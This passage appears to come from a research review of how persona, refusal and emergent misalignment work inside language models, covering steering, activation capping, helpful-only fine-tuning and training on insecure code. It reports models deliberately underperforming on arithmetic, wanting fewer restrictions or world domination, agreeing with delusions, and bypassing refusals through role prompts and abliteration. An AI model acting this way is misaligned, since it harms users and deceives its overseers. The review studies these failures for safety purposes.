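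They then trained classifiers on questions with known answers to judge from a model's activations whether the true answer was yes. In some training cases, the model had to answer yes or no regardless of the truth, so that the classifiers could learn to distinguish what the model represents as true from what it is about to say. For the question of whether Qwen3-32B is sentient, the most accurate classifier put the probability of yes at 0.09, close to the model's stated answer. That probability stayed below 0.35 even when a system prompt forced the model to say yes. Two other classifiers mostly followed the forced answer, so the conclusion depends largely on the most accurate one.

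Kaiser and Enderby offer two ways to reconcile their results with those of Berg and colleagues. The features linked to deception may track compliance with post-training, so that weakening them gives the model a different belief about itself instead of revealing a hidden one. Or the prompt about focus may create the internal state that the model then describes, in which case the model would have no such state to report when asked a plain question. Kaiser and Enderby plan to run their classifiers on models that have just received the prompt about focus. If the classifiers' results then matched the claims of experience, the prompt would have changed what the model represents as true about itself as well as what it says. Even that would not show that the model has experiences, because a model can be wrong about itself without lying.

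## How persona and refusal interact inside the model

Kaiser and Enderby studied a model's activations as well as its answers. Other researchers have studied activations to find out what connects persona and refusal. Lu and colleagues' assistant axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character, and Zhong and Li tried to find the layers at which a persona stops a model from refusing.

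### Extracting the assistant axis

Lu and colleagues gave each of their three models five system prompts for every one of the 275 roles, and asked each role the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. They used a judge model to discard replies in which the model had not taken on the role. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies, and did the same for the model's default answers. The axis is the difference:

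a = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean activation of the fully played roles)

The axis points in much the same direction as the main line of variation among the roles, which a standard statistical method finds without using information about which replies came from the assistant. In the middle layer of all three models, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71. This agreement matters more than the existence of the axis, since subtracting averages always gives some direction. The pattern did not hold in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three, where the default assistant did not sit at either end of the main line.

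In Qwen 3 32B, traits such as transparent, grounded and flexible lie towards the assistant end of the axis, and enigmatic, subversive and dramatic lie towards the other. Several of these describe a way of speaking as much as a character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction as a measuring scale, without treating it as the one true assistant direction. It reports that internal features active mainly when a model writes stories can also move the model between the assistant and role-play. The axis may therefore partly measure discourse mode, meaning the kind of text the model is producing.

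The axis also depends on language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a comparable assistant direction in other languages. The average cosine similarity between these directions and the English one was 0.92 for languages with plentiful training data and 0.71 for those with little.

### What moves a model along it

Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing mostly kept the tested models near the assistant end. Conversations resembling therapy and philosophical conversations about AI moved them away from it. The models moved furthest from it after messages that disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular author's voice, or pressed them to describe their own processes and experience. This last kind of message resembles the prompts about attention that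 led models to report experience in Berg and colleagues' study.

The user's latest message alone accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model that seems to be gradually losing its character may therefore be partly responding to a user whose messages are becoming more intense.

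A model can also move back towards the assistant end. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B began far from that end, playing an information broker who arranged insider trading, and ordinary requests for explanations brought it back. It had consistently given out unethical information, but when the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that their fictional characters' refusals moved back towards the default assistant's over a long series of ordinary requests.

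Coding may be less protective in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mostly in their register and how they described themselves. A single reminder largely restored their usual manner. Both this result and Lu and colleagues' can be right, because the *ContextEcho* sessions were much longer and the study scored replies instead of activations.

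### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant predicts harm. They had the model answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then sent it a harmful request. The first reply's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the second message, which accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely answered harmfully. Further away, the rate depended on the role. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

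To keep a model near the assistant, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which sets a minimum τ for the activation's component along the axis. With â as the axis rescaled to length 1,

h′ = h + max(τ − h·â, 0) â

If h = (3, 4) and â = (1, 0), the component of h along â is 3, so a minimum of 5 changes h to (5, 4) and a minimum of 2 leaves it unchanged. Unlike ordinary steering, capping does nothing while the model stays within its usual range.

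They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play someone likely to comply, then asked a harmful question. Without capping, between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of these prompts produced harmful answers, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the harmful questions alone. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent.

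Even a 60 percent reduction would leave more than a quarter of the prompts working. The true benefit may also be somewhat smaller, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same tests. They then checked the settings in a few conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress talked about leaving the world behind, and Llama 3.3 70B encouraged the idea. With capping, the model identified the distress and suggested contacting other people.

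When Lu and colleagues steered the models towards the assistant end, most of the protection seemed to come from harmless answers rather than refusals. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Asked in the role of an eco-extremist how to disrupt businesses, Llama 3.3 70B suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with it. Counting only refusals would miss most of this improvement.

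### Steering towards compliance

To study refusal, Zhong and Li computed a "compliant persona" direction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. These models pass each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama, 28 in Qwen), and each layer adds to the activation it receives. Zhong and Li added the persona direction at layer 20 and gave the models 313 harmful requests. They then projected the direction out at various layers to see where this would bring refusals back.

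| Condition | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Refusals, Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Steered towards compliance | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Steered, persona projected out at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Steered, persona projected out at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Steered, persona projected out at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Steered, persona projected out at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
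| Steered, random direction projected out at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

In Llama, only 42.2 percent of the steered replies counted as real compliance, and most of the rest were degenerate. In Qwen, steering raised compliance from 5.1 to 30.0 percent and degenerate replies from 25.9 to 38.0 percent.

Both categories are less clear than their names suggest. "Degenerate" covers every reply without a stock refusal phrase that neither of two harm classifiers flags. This would include a coherent, harmless redirection, which may be why a quarter of the unsteered Qwen model's replies were labelled degenerate. Both steered models answered 50 harmless questions coherently, so the steering had not broken them in general.

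The 42.2 percent compliance figure comes mainly from one of the two classifiers, Llama Guard. The other, StrongREJECT, scores harm from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5. Its average score for the steered Llama model was 0.07, so it flagged at most 14 percent of the replies. Llama Guard alone therefore accounts for at least two thirds of the compliance figure.

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes that it should refuse, but that the persona acts as a gate, stopping the late layers from expressing the refusal.

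### Testing the claim of mediation

The claim makes persona a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Their main evidence is that refusals returned to 96.8 percent when they projected the persona direction out at layer 20. But they had also added it at layer 20, and the algebra is simple:

(h + αv) − ((h + αv)·v̂)v̂ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Removing v eliminates the steering term αv, whatever its strength, and leaves the unsteered model without its own component along v. Any vector that reduced refusals would therefore pass this test, even one unrelated to persona, as long as removing it did not itself damage the model.

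Llama refused almost as often without its natural persona component (96.8 percent) as with it (97.4 percent), so refusal in the ordinary model doesn't depend on that component. The component could still block refusal when it becomes unusually large.

Zhong and Li add the vector after layer 18, so projecting the direction out at layer 18 can't remove it. The failure to restore refusals there is therefore expected and doesn't help locate a gate.

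Layer 22 is more informative, because two more layers have processed the added vector by then. The share of lost refusals that returned in Llama was

(85.9 − 1.6) / (97.4 − 1.6) = 84.3 / 95.8 ≈ 88 percent

By layer 24 the share was 50 percent. So at layer 22 most of the effect still depended on the added direction, and over the next two layers much of it spread to other parts of the activation, where the projection could no longer remove it. This is evidence about when an artificially added direction takes effect, but it can't show that a persona set by a prompt or by training suppresses refusal in the same way.

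In Qwen, the projection at layer 22 restored 118 percent of the refusal lost to steering, meaning the model refused more often than it had before steering. Either the projection did more than undo the steering, or the excess was due to chance. Applying the same projection to the unsteered model would help distinguish between these explanations.

Projecting out a random direction is a weak control, because a single random direction among thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with the persona vector, so removing it was bound to leave the steering almost unchanged. Zhong and Li did not steer the models along a random direction, so their results don't show whether any equally strong steering at layer 20 would reduce refusals.

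Zhong and Li also argue from the order of events inside the model. Adding the refusal direction to the steered models at an early layer did not restore refusals, while adding it at late layers partly did. But the early addition seems to have changed the replies in some other way. Under Zhong and Li's criteria, 95.8 percent of Llama's replies after the early addition counted as harmful compliance, yet a separate judge that rated leaked harmful information from 0 to 3 gave them an average of 0.01. Replies with almost no harmful information are poor evidence that the persona had overpowered a refusal.

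### Nearly perpendicular directions

Zhong and Li also infer that the compliant persona doesn't simply cancel refusal. They base this on the cosine similarity between the compliant and refusal directions, which was −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen, where −1 would mean exact opposites.

Whether steering with the persona vector cancels refusal depends on the size of the push as well as its angle. A push of length 10 at a cosine of −0.279 to the refusal direction moves the activation 2.8 units against refusal, which might be enough to cancel it. Zhong and Li acknowledge this opposing component in their appendix. They could have subtracted it from the persona vector and steered with the remainder. If refusals still collapsed, cancellation along that direction could not be the explanation.

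The compliant direction may also be less of a persona than its name implies. Zhong and Li computed it by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to evade, withhold and refuse. A vector that separates answering from refusing would reduce refusals whether or not it represented a character. A better test would start with a prompted persona, such as one of the role-play characters that lower refusal, and project out a direction computed without any mention of refusing. If refusals came back, the evidence that persona mediates refusal would be much stronger.

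The compliant direction had a cosine similarity of 0.100 with the assistant axis in Llama and 0.127 in Qwen, so steering along it moved the models slightly towards the assistant, if anything. On this measure, leaving the assistant persona was not why they stopped refusing. The refusal direction was also nearly perpendicular to the axis, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that steering towards the assistant made answers safer without adding many refusals.

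### More than one kind of refusal

Zhong and Li treat refusal as one direction, whereas Joad and colleagues found a different direction for each of their 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. These directions form two broad groups, one for refusals based on safety or policy and one for replies to requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

The evidence that all 11 steering directions have much the same effect is weaker than the headline figures suggest. At the steering strengths in the main results, Gemma 2 9B refused 92 to 100 percent of harmful requests and 93 to 100 percent of harmless ones, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. Joad and colleagues did see a similar trade-off at lower strengths, though, with refusals of harmless requests rising more gradually.

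Projecting directions out showed a larger difference. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the second group. In another of the paper's tests, on a pool of harmful prompts from all the categories, removing the safety direction reversed only 2 to 14 percent of refusals, depending on the model, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together reversed far more. The two tests give different estimates of how much the safety direction controls, but both suggest that refusal has a shared part and some specialised ones.

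Joad and colleagues found the same structure with sparse autoencoders, tools that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal. A larger set was specific to particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers or a terse "I don't understand". They say their interventions don't establish causal mediation.

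Other work also suggests that refusal may not be a single mechanism. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that refusals of harmless requests vary along more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), the geometry of refusal depends partly on training, and training on refusals with more varied opening phrases can spread refusal over more directions. The number of directions may therefore depend partly on the style of the training refusals.

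Some of Joad and colleagues' refusal directions are close to perpendicular to each other but still make a model refuse. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that compliance and refusal are separate mechanisms, which further weakens Zhong and Li's geometric argument. They also counted only stock phrases such as "I can't" in reply to harmful requests, so their experiment doesn't show whether a compliant persona also stops a model from saying that a question is unclear or from declining in other words.

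### Training models never to refuse

Changing whether a model refuses can also change its persona. Some developers train "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, because testers can't measure a model's dangerous abilities if it refuses to use them. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examines five such models. Three are versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The others are Jinx 32B, based on Qwen3-32B, and a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B altered by abliteration, the removal of a refusal direction.

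Jinx was often badly misaligned. It answered ordinary questions by suggesting crimes and saying it wanted world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 had milder and less frequent problems, usually a stated wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the five models agreed with users who expressed delusions. Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often said they regretted a harmful answer when the user asked about it, which suggests that training had changed their behaviour more than the character they presented.

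The researchers didn't know how most of these models had been trained, so they trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used examples of compliance with harmful requests, and mathematics problems to preserve ability. The resulting models showed the same faults and generally became more misaligned as training went on. As a control, the researchers replaced the harmful examples in the supervised stage of training with the same amount of harmless data. Those models mostly continued to refuse harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, so further training alone doesn't explain the result.

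The tone of the compliant answers may matter too. A commenter who had run similar experiments reported that neutral answers to harmful requests caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic ones. If that is right, some of the misalignment comes from the character the answers convey and not from compliance itself.

Training models not to refuse also changed their tone. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something unrelated, the original models almost always expressed sympathy, but many helpful-only models just answered the question. A system prompt asking for compassion partly restored the sympathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training left refusal rates about the same, so removing refusal may affect warmth more than adding warmth affects refusal.

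To prevent the side effects, the researchers wrote a set of principles for a helpful-only character and trained the models on questions about it. In some versions they also trained on synthetic documents based on the principles. These models still complied with harmful requests, but they were less misaligned, expressed less regret and more often obeyed a system prompt that told them to refuse. Training a model never to refuse therefore does not always make it broadly misaligned.

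It is less clear that a coherent character made the difference. The researchers say they had to specify particular behaviours, such as obeying a system prompt that asks for refusals, because these did not follow from a general description of the character. Some of the improvement may come from training directly on the behaviours they later tested. Specifying a behaviour didn't always work either, since the models often agreed with delusions despite being trained not to. The versions trained on synthetic documents also deliberately did badly on arithmetic more often when a good score would have interfered with a goal.

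Refusal doesn't come only from safety training. Some pretrained models often refused harmful requests after being trained on nothing but harmless mathematics conversations. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects a character the model could already produce, which may come with some refusals. Training these pretrained models to comply often caused more misalignment than training finished chat models to comply.

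Character training only partly protects a model against later pressure. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) rewarded character-trained models for not refusing under certain conditions. Every model then took harmful actions more often in a test of agent behaviour, and none of the written sets of principles consistently held up better than the others. Severe, broad misalignment still stayed near zero, so these models could lose much of their tendency to refuse without losing the rest of their character.

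## How training on a narrow task can change the whole persona

Training a model on one narrow task can change much of its character. The model may still refuse most harmful requests but give malicious answers to innocent questions. This is called emergent misalignment, and many researchers explain it as a change of persona.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, and *Nature* published an extended version of the work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The requests never mentioned security, and the answers contained only code. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the system alter the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests.

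Betley and colleagues then asked the trained model eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm and coherence, and left out the incoherent ones. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers, while the trained model did 20 percent of the time. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines that might make them woozy.

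The 20 percent figure depends on the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6 percent on a larger set of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. On the selected questions, Betley and colleagues found almost no misalignment in weaker models and about 50 percent in GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues used two controls to find out what in the training data caused the misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code isn't enough to cause it. Models trained on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class, so the flawed code alone isn't enough. They suggest that the misalignment comes from the intention the answers seem to reveal, since inserting a flaw that nobody asked for looks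 malicious.

The second control does not give the same result in every model. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on both sets, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned after the ordinary insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the educational version. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who found that emergent misalignment largely failed to appear across open models. The evidence that intention matters therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's models.

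Training on data other than code can also make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued sequences of numbers. They then removed this instruction and trained another copy of the model on the sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The trained copy gave misaligned answers, most often when the question required the same answer format as the training data. Training on numbers produced without the instruction had almost no effect.

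The requested format also affected the insecure-code models. Asking for answers as Python strings raised the rate of misalignment, even in models that had shown none on the plain questions. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that training on poems weakened refusal most when the harmful request also asked for a poem.

### Misaligned but still refusing

Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code models with models trained not to refuse. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, even though they gave harmful answers to other questions. The models trained not to refuse helped with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. Detecting both problems therefore requires harmful requests to test for refusal, and innocent questions to reveal the broad misalignment that a refusal test would mostly miss.

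This makes it unlikely that insecure code causes misalignment simply by weakening refusal. But the two problems can occur together, as in the helpful-only models discussed above, which became more misaligned as they learned to comply. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) also found that training four open models on subtly harmful advice reduced the activity of internal features linked to refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. A model can apparently lose some of its refusal-linked activity and still refuse an obviously harmful request.

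### From flawed code to a kind of speaker

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is one version of the persona account. In simplified form, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

P(y given x) = sum over personas k of wₖ × P(y given x and k)

where wₖ is the weight that the model gives to persona k. In a finished chat model, the helpful assistant has nearly all the weight.

Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code makes it more likely to write such code. Training could do this by changing only how the assistant writes code. It could also make the model more likely to adopt personas that would have written insecure code anyway, such as a malicious or sarcastic programmer. Those personas also have opinions about power, women and money, so the model's answers on these subjects would change too.

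How far the weights should move depends on how much more likely one speaker is than another to produce the training data D:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(D given A) / P(D given B)

Suppose A is a malicious programmer and B a helpful one. A is far more likely than B to write security flaws that nobody requested, so the ratio is large. When a teacher asks for flawed code, a helpful programmer would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the ratio is close to 1 and the weights barely change. This is consistent with the result of Betley and colleagues' second control.

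Training does not literally carry out this calculation. A commenter on *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, an informal experiment posted on LessWrong, described fine-tuning as something like such an update, but trusted that general picture more than any detailed theory of how a model implements it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) also points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be.

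If the alternative speakers come from pretraining, a model that has only been pretrained should also be susceptible to emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code, and it became more misaligned than the post-trained version did. They had to put their questions inside the code for a web application, because the model answered everything with code. This makes misalignment harder to measure, since an answer such as a pop-up reading "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned reply. Still, the result suggests that post-training alone does not explain emergent misalignment.

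### Persona features and persona vectors

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) provides some of the internal evidence for the account. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o to give wrong information in one field at a time. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that became more active after training. One feature's activity rose notably more after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as a Nazi war criminal and a villain in a story, so the researchers called it the "misaligned persona" feature. In the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, it was most active on prompts that try to get round safety training by assigning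 the model an unusual character.

Steering the original model towards this feature produced misaligned answers, but at the strength this required, some answers were incoherent or ended abruptly. Steering the fine-tuned models away from the feature reduced their misalignment. It nearly eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but had a smaller effect on one trained on bad legal information.

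OpenAI also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the original model sometimes mentioned its role as ChatGPT, while the trained model occasionally described itself as a different character, including a "bad boy persona". These remarks fit the persona account well, but they don't appear consistently, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer.

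Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for whole traits instead of features. They used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that each represent a trait such as evil or dishonesty. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Chen and colleagues' work, models showed a trait more strongly the further fine-tuning moved them along its vector. Chen and colleagues proposed measuring training data against the vectors to flag risky datasets before training. They also tried penalizing movement along a vector during training, but this worked less well because, as Nadaf reports, the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

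### Removing a persona during training

Comparing a model before and after harmful training may find a feature that the training changed, but it may not show that the feature was needed for the change. Nadaf tried to avoid this problem by extracting the relevant directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training.

The model first wrote a reply under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the same reply through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the reply was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four unrelated fields and found that the resulting directions overlapped about 657 times more than chance. Together they form a subspace, a small set of directions that one can treat as a unit.

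Nadaf repeated the procedure with descriptions of the speaker's style. About 82 percent of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. The 18 percent overlap is over 100 times what would be expected by chance. Persona and style are therefore distinct in this model but share a component.

To project out a subspace, one removes the activation's component along each of its perpendicular unit directions û₁, û₂ and so on:

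h′ = h − (h·û₁)û₁ − (h·û₂)û₂ − …

Nadaf applied this at every step of fine-tuning on harmful advice. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model as it ran. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model rated both misaligned and coherent.

| Condition | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, random subspace projected out | 27.5 |
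| Harmful fine-tuning, persona subspace projected out | 0.0 |
| Original model | 0.0 |
| Original model, persona subspace added at moderate strength | 5.6 |
| Original model, persona subspace added at greater strength | 19.8 |
| Original model, persona subspace added at the highest usable strength | 45.4 |

Adding a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment. The persona subspace overlapped with Lu and colleagues' assistant axis, so Nadaf took out the shared part and repeated the removal. Misalignment was still zero, which means the result doesn't depend on interfering with the assistant axis.

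Nadaf acknowledges a serious weakness in the removal result. The fine-tuned model no longer gave harmful advice even in the field it was trained on. A model that can't learn the narrow task has nothing to generalise from, and the projection may have removed the ability to represent any bad character. But Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour on the same alignment scale as the broad behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether this happened.

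The directions came from telling the model that the speaker was reckless, so adding them should have much the same effect as that description. This makes the large effect of adding them less surprising. The result still shows that a general description of a reckless speaker is enough to produce the kind of answers that appear after narrow training.

Timing mattered a great deal. Projecting the same subspace out of a model after harmful training removed only 36 percent of its misalignment. Either the trained model had other ways to express the character, or removal is weaker at that stage. In a smaller model, Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. They think training compensated for the steering. Steering and projection can therefore have opposite effects during training, even when both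 are meant to weaken the same persona.

Nadaf also examined the first training step, before the model had learned anything. The step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the step on educational code did, in 69 percent of the groups of questions. But a step on harmless conversation favoured them more than either. So the apparent intent behind the data makes a small difference, but any fine-tuning also causes a much larger drift, which the persona account doesn't explain.

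### Tracing the features to web text

If these features exist before fine-tuning, they probably come from something in the pretraining data, and Vetter and colleagues tried to find out what. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. This made 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers to the eight open questions misaligned. Training on good advice in the same fields produced almost no misaligned answers.

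Vetter and colleagues then compared how active each feature was in the two versions. Features for attempts to bypass a model's rules, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active after harmful training. When they steered the original models along 126 features that looked relevant, 25 made the models misaligned. One in Gemma 3 27B, associated with an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with 35 percent after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

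Strengthening some features reduced misalignment instead. In Llama-3.1-8B trained on harmful medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant lowered misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. This supports the idea that another persona had partly replaced the assistant, and it is better evidence than a rise in villainous features alone.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the texts that most activated the features. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and writing about getting round restrictions. The sarcasm features activated on mocking or ironic writing about almost any subject. A feature that contributes to misalignment can therefore respond to a way of speaking more than to a harmful topic.

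The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the million documents came from a public collection that is probably similar. A document that activates a feature may not have helped create it. To show that such documents created the feature, someone would have to pretrain a model without them.

Vetter and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on the documents could produce misalignment. For three features, they turned the most relevant documents into answers to invented prompts, keeping the human writing largely intact. Training on these raised misalignment to at most 4.6 percent, and 32 percent of that model's answers were incoherent. When they instead had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the documents, misalignment reached 10.4 percent with few incoherent answers. Fine-tuning the same model with the same settings on new pairs inspired by random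 documents gave 4.0 percent.

Both the content and the form of the documents therefore matter. Perhaps an answer in the usual assistant format presents a villain's traits as the assistant's own, whereas a passage from a story only describes a villain. But model-written text could also differ from human writing in other ways that make training more effective. Training on question-and-answer pairs written by people about the same subjects would help separate the two explanations.

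### Harmless facts and bad taste

According to the persona account, harmless training data can change a model's character if it points to a particular kind of speaker. Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it weird generalisation. They fine-tuned models on first-person answers containing true and individually harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music. No single fact identified him, but the trained models took on his identity and gave different answers to unrelated ethical questions.

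Berczi, Kim and colleagues reproduced part of this without training, by putting the same kind of question-and-answer pairs in the prompt. With about six pairs, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time. With about ten, it usually did, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

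The change was sudden, as one would expect if each fact multiplies the odds. Suppose that the odds of Hitler against the assistant start at 1 to 729, and that each fact is three times as likely to come from Hitler. After three facts the odds are 1 to 27, a probability of about 4 percent. After six they are even, and after nine they are 27 to 1, about 96 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but Berczi and colleagues fitted a curve of this shape to their results. They propose that fine-tuning and prompts add to the same total:

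log odds of the persona = initial log odds + effect of fine-tuning + effect of the prompt

Ordinary assistant answers in the prompt can serve as evidence against the persona. In GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on the Hitler facts, adding such answers recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14 percent after five. This fits the formula, since more training would take a larger effect from the prompt to cancel.

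However, the prompt method failed for three other sets of facts that had worked in fine-tuning. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or archaic bird names produced essentially no change in persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the method works only when the examples point to a well-known character. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning on bird names could make a model act as if it were in the nineteenth century. Imitation is also less surprising after a prompt full of Hitler's answers than after fine-tuning, because such a prompt strongly cues the model to produce more of them.

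Woodruff (2025) found some emergent misalignment even in models trained only on unusual aesthetic preferences, which convey less of a character than the data described above. In a comment on *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a researcher from the insecure-code experiment noted that training on popular preferences had no such effect.

That post describes an experiment with 200 correct but scatological answers. For example, the assistant replies "Dog poo" when asked what one might find on a pavement. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers, and another copy of Claude found nothing harmful in them. The experimenter trained GPT-4.1-nano on them and asked it the eight open questions 200 times each. Harmful answers were rare, but they included a wish to hack into government systems and advice to mix household cleaning products.

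Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code experiment, pointed out that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce 1 or 2 percent misaligned answers on these questions. The experimenter then trained a control on normal answers to the same questions, and it gave fewer harmful replies. But the control answers were also much more probable under the original model than the scatological ones, so training on them had to change the model less. The initial loss, which measures how improbable the training answers are under the model, was about 3 for the control data and 6 for the scatological data. If this is an average per token, a typical token had a probability of about 5 percent (e⁻³) in the control answers and about 0.25 percent (e⁻⁶) in the scatological answers.

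Several commenters wondered whether unfamiliar answers of any kind would have the same effect. An assistant could plausibly express popular preferences, write secure code or write insecure code that the user had requested, and training on these didn't misalign the models. One commenter tested the idea by rewriting the scatological answers in mystical language about universal awareness. The initial loss was even higher, about 7, yet the training produced less misalignment. This small test suggests that unfamiliarity isn't enough, and that what the answers imply about the speaker also matters. Someone who constantly brings up excrement may seem less well behaved than a mystic, just as Hunter's swearing model seemed to have acquired the manners of someone who swears a lot.

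### Easier solutions and knowingly false answers

The persona account explains what kind of broad change to expect, but not why training causes one. Training could instead teach a model to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that training produces a broad change because it is easier to learn than a narrow one. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both the bad advice and when not to give it.

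The two accounts can both be true. If a model already represents a reckless speaker, moving towards that speaker may be the easy solution, and Nadaf suggests that the persona subspace explains why. But a model could also change broadly because the change is easy to learn, without taking on a coherent character, so evidence for one account isn't automatically evidence for the other.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose a different cause, a conflict between what a model learns to say and what it still represents as true. They had models write wrong answers to questions in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted the answers into five levels of severity. In trivia, a milder error put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while a severe one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After Qwen3.6-27B was trained on the mildest mathematical errors, 4 percent of its answers to unrelated questions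 were misaligned, compared with more than 60 percent after training on the most severe. The model mostly kept its general abilities.

After training, the model stated wrong answers in conversation but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment. But the more severe errors are also stranger, so we can't tell from this experiment alone whether the cause is the model's disbelief in the errors or their unfamiliarity.

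Their second experiment keeps the false claim the same but changes how the training answers are produced. For each of 12 recent events, one set of answers came from a model told to assert a false outcome and never admit this. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the false outcome had happened. The researchers removed these instructions before training. The answers based on a story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on answers from the model told to assert the falsehood, those that still represented the true outcome more strongly tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 after leaving out one fact, about Pluto.

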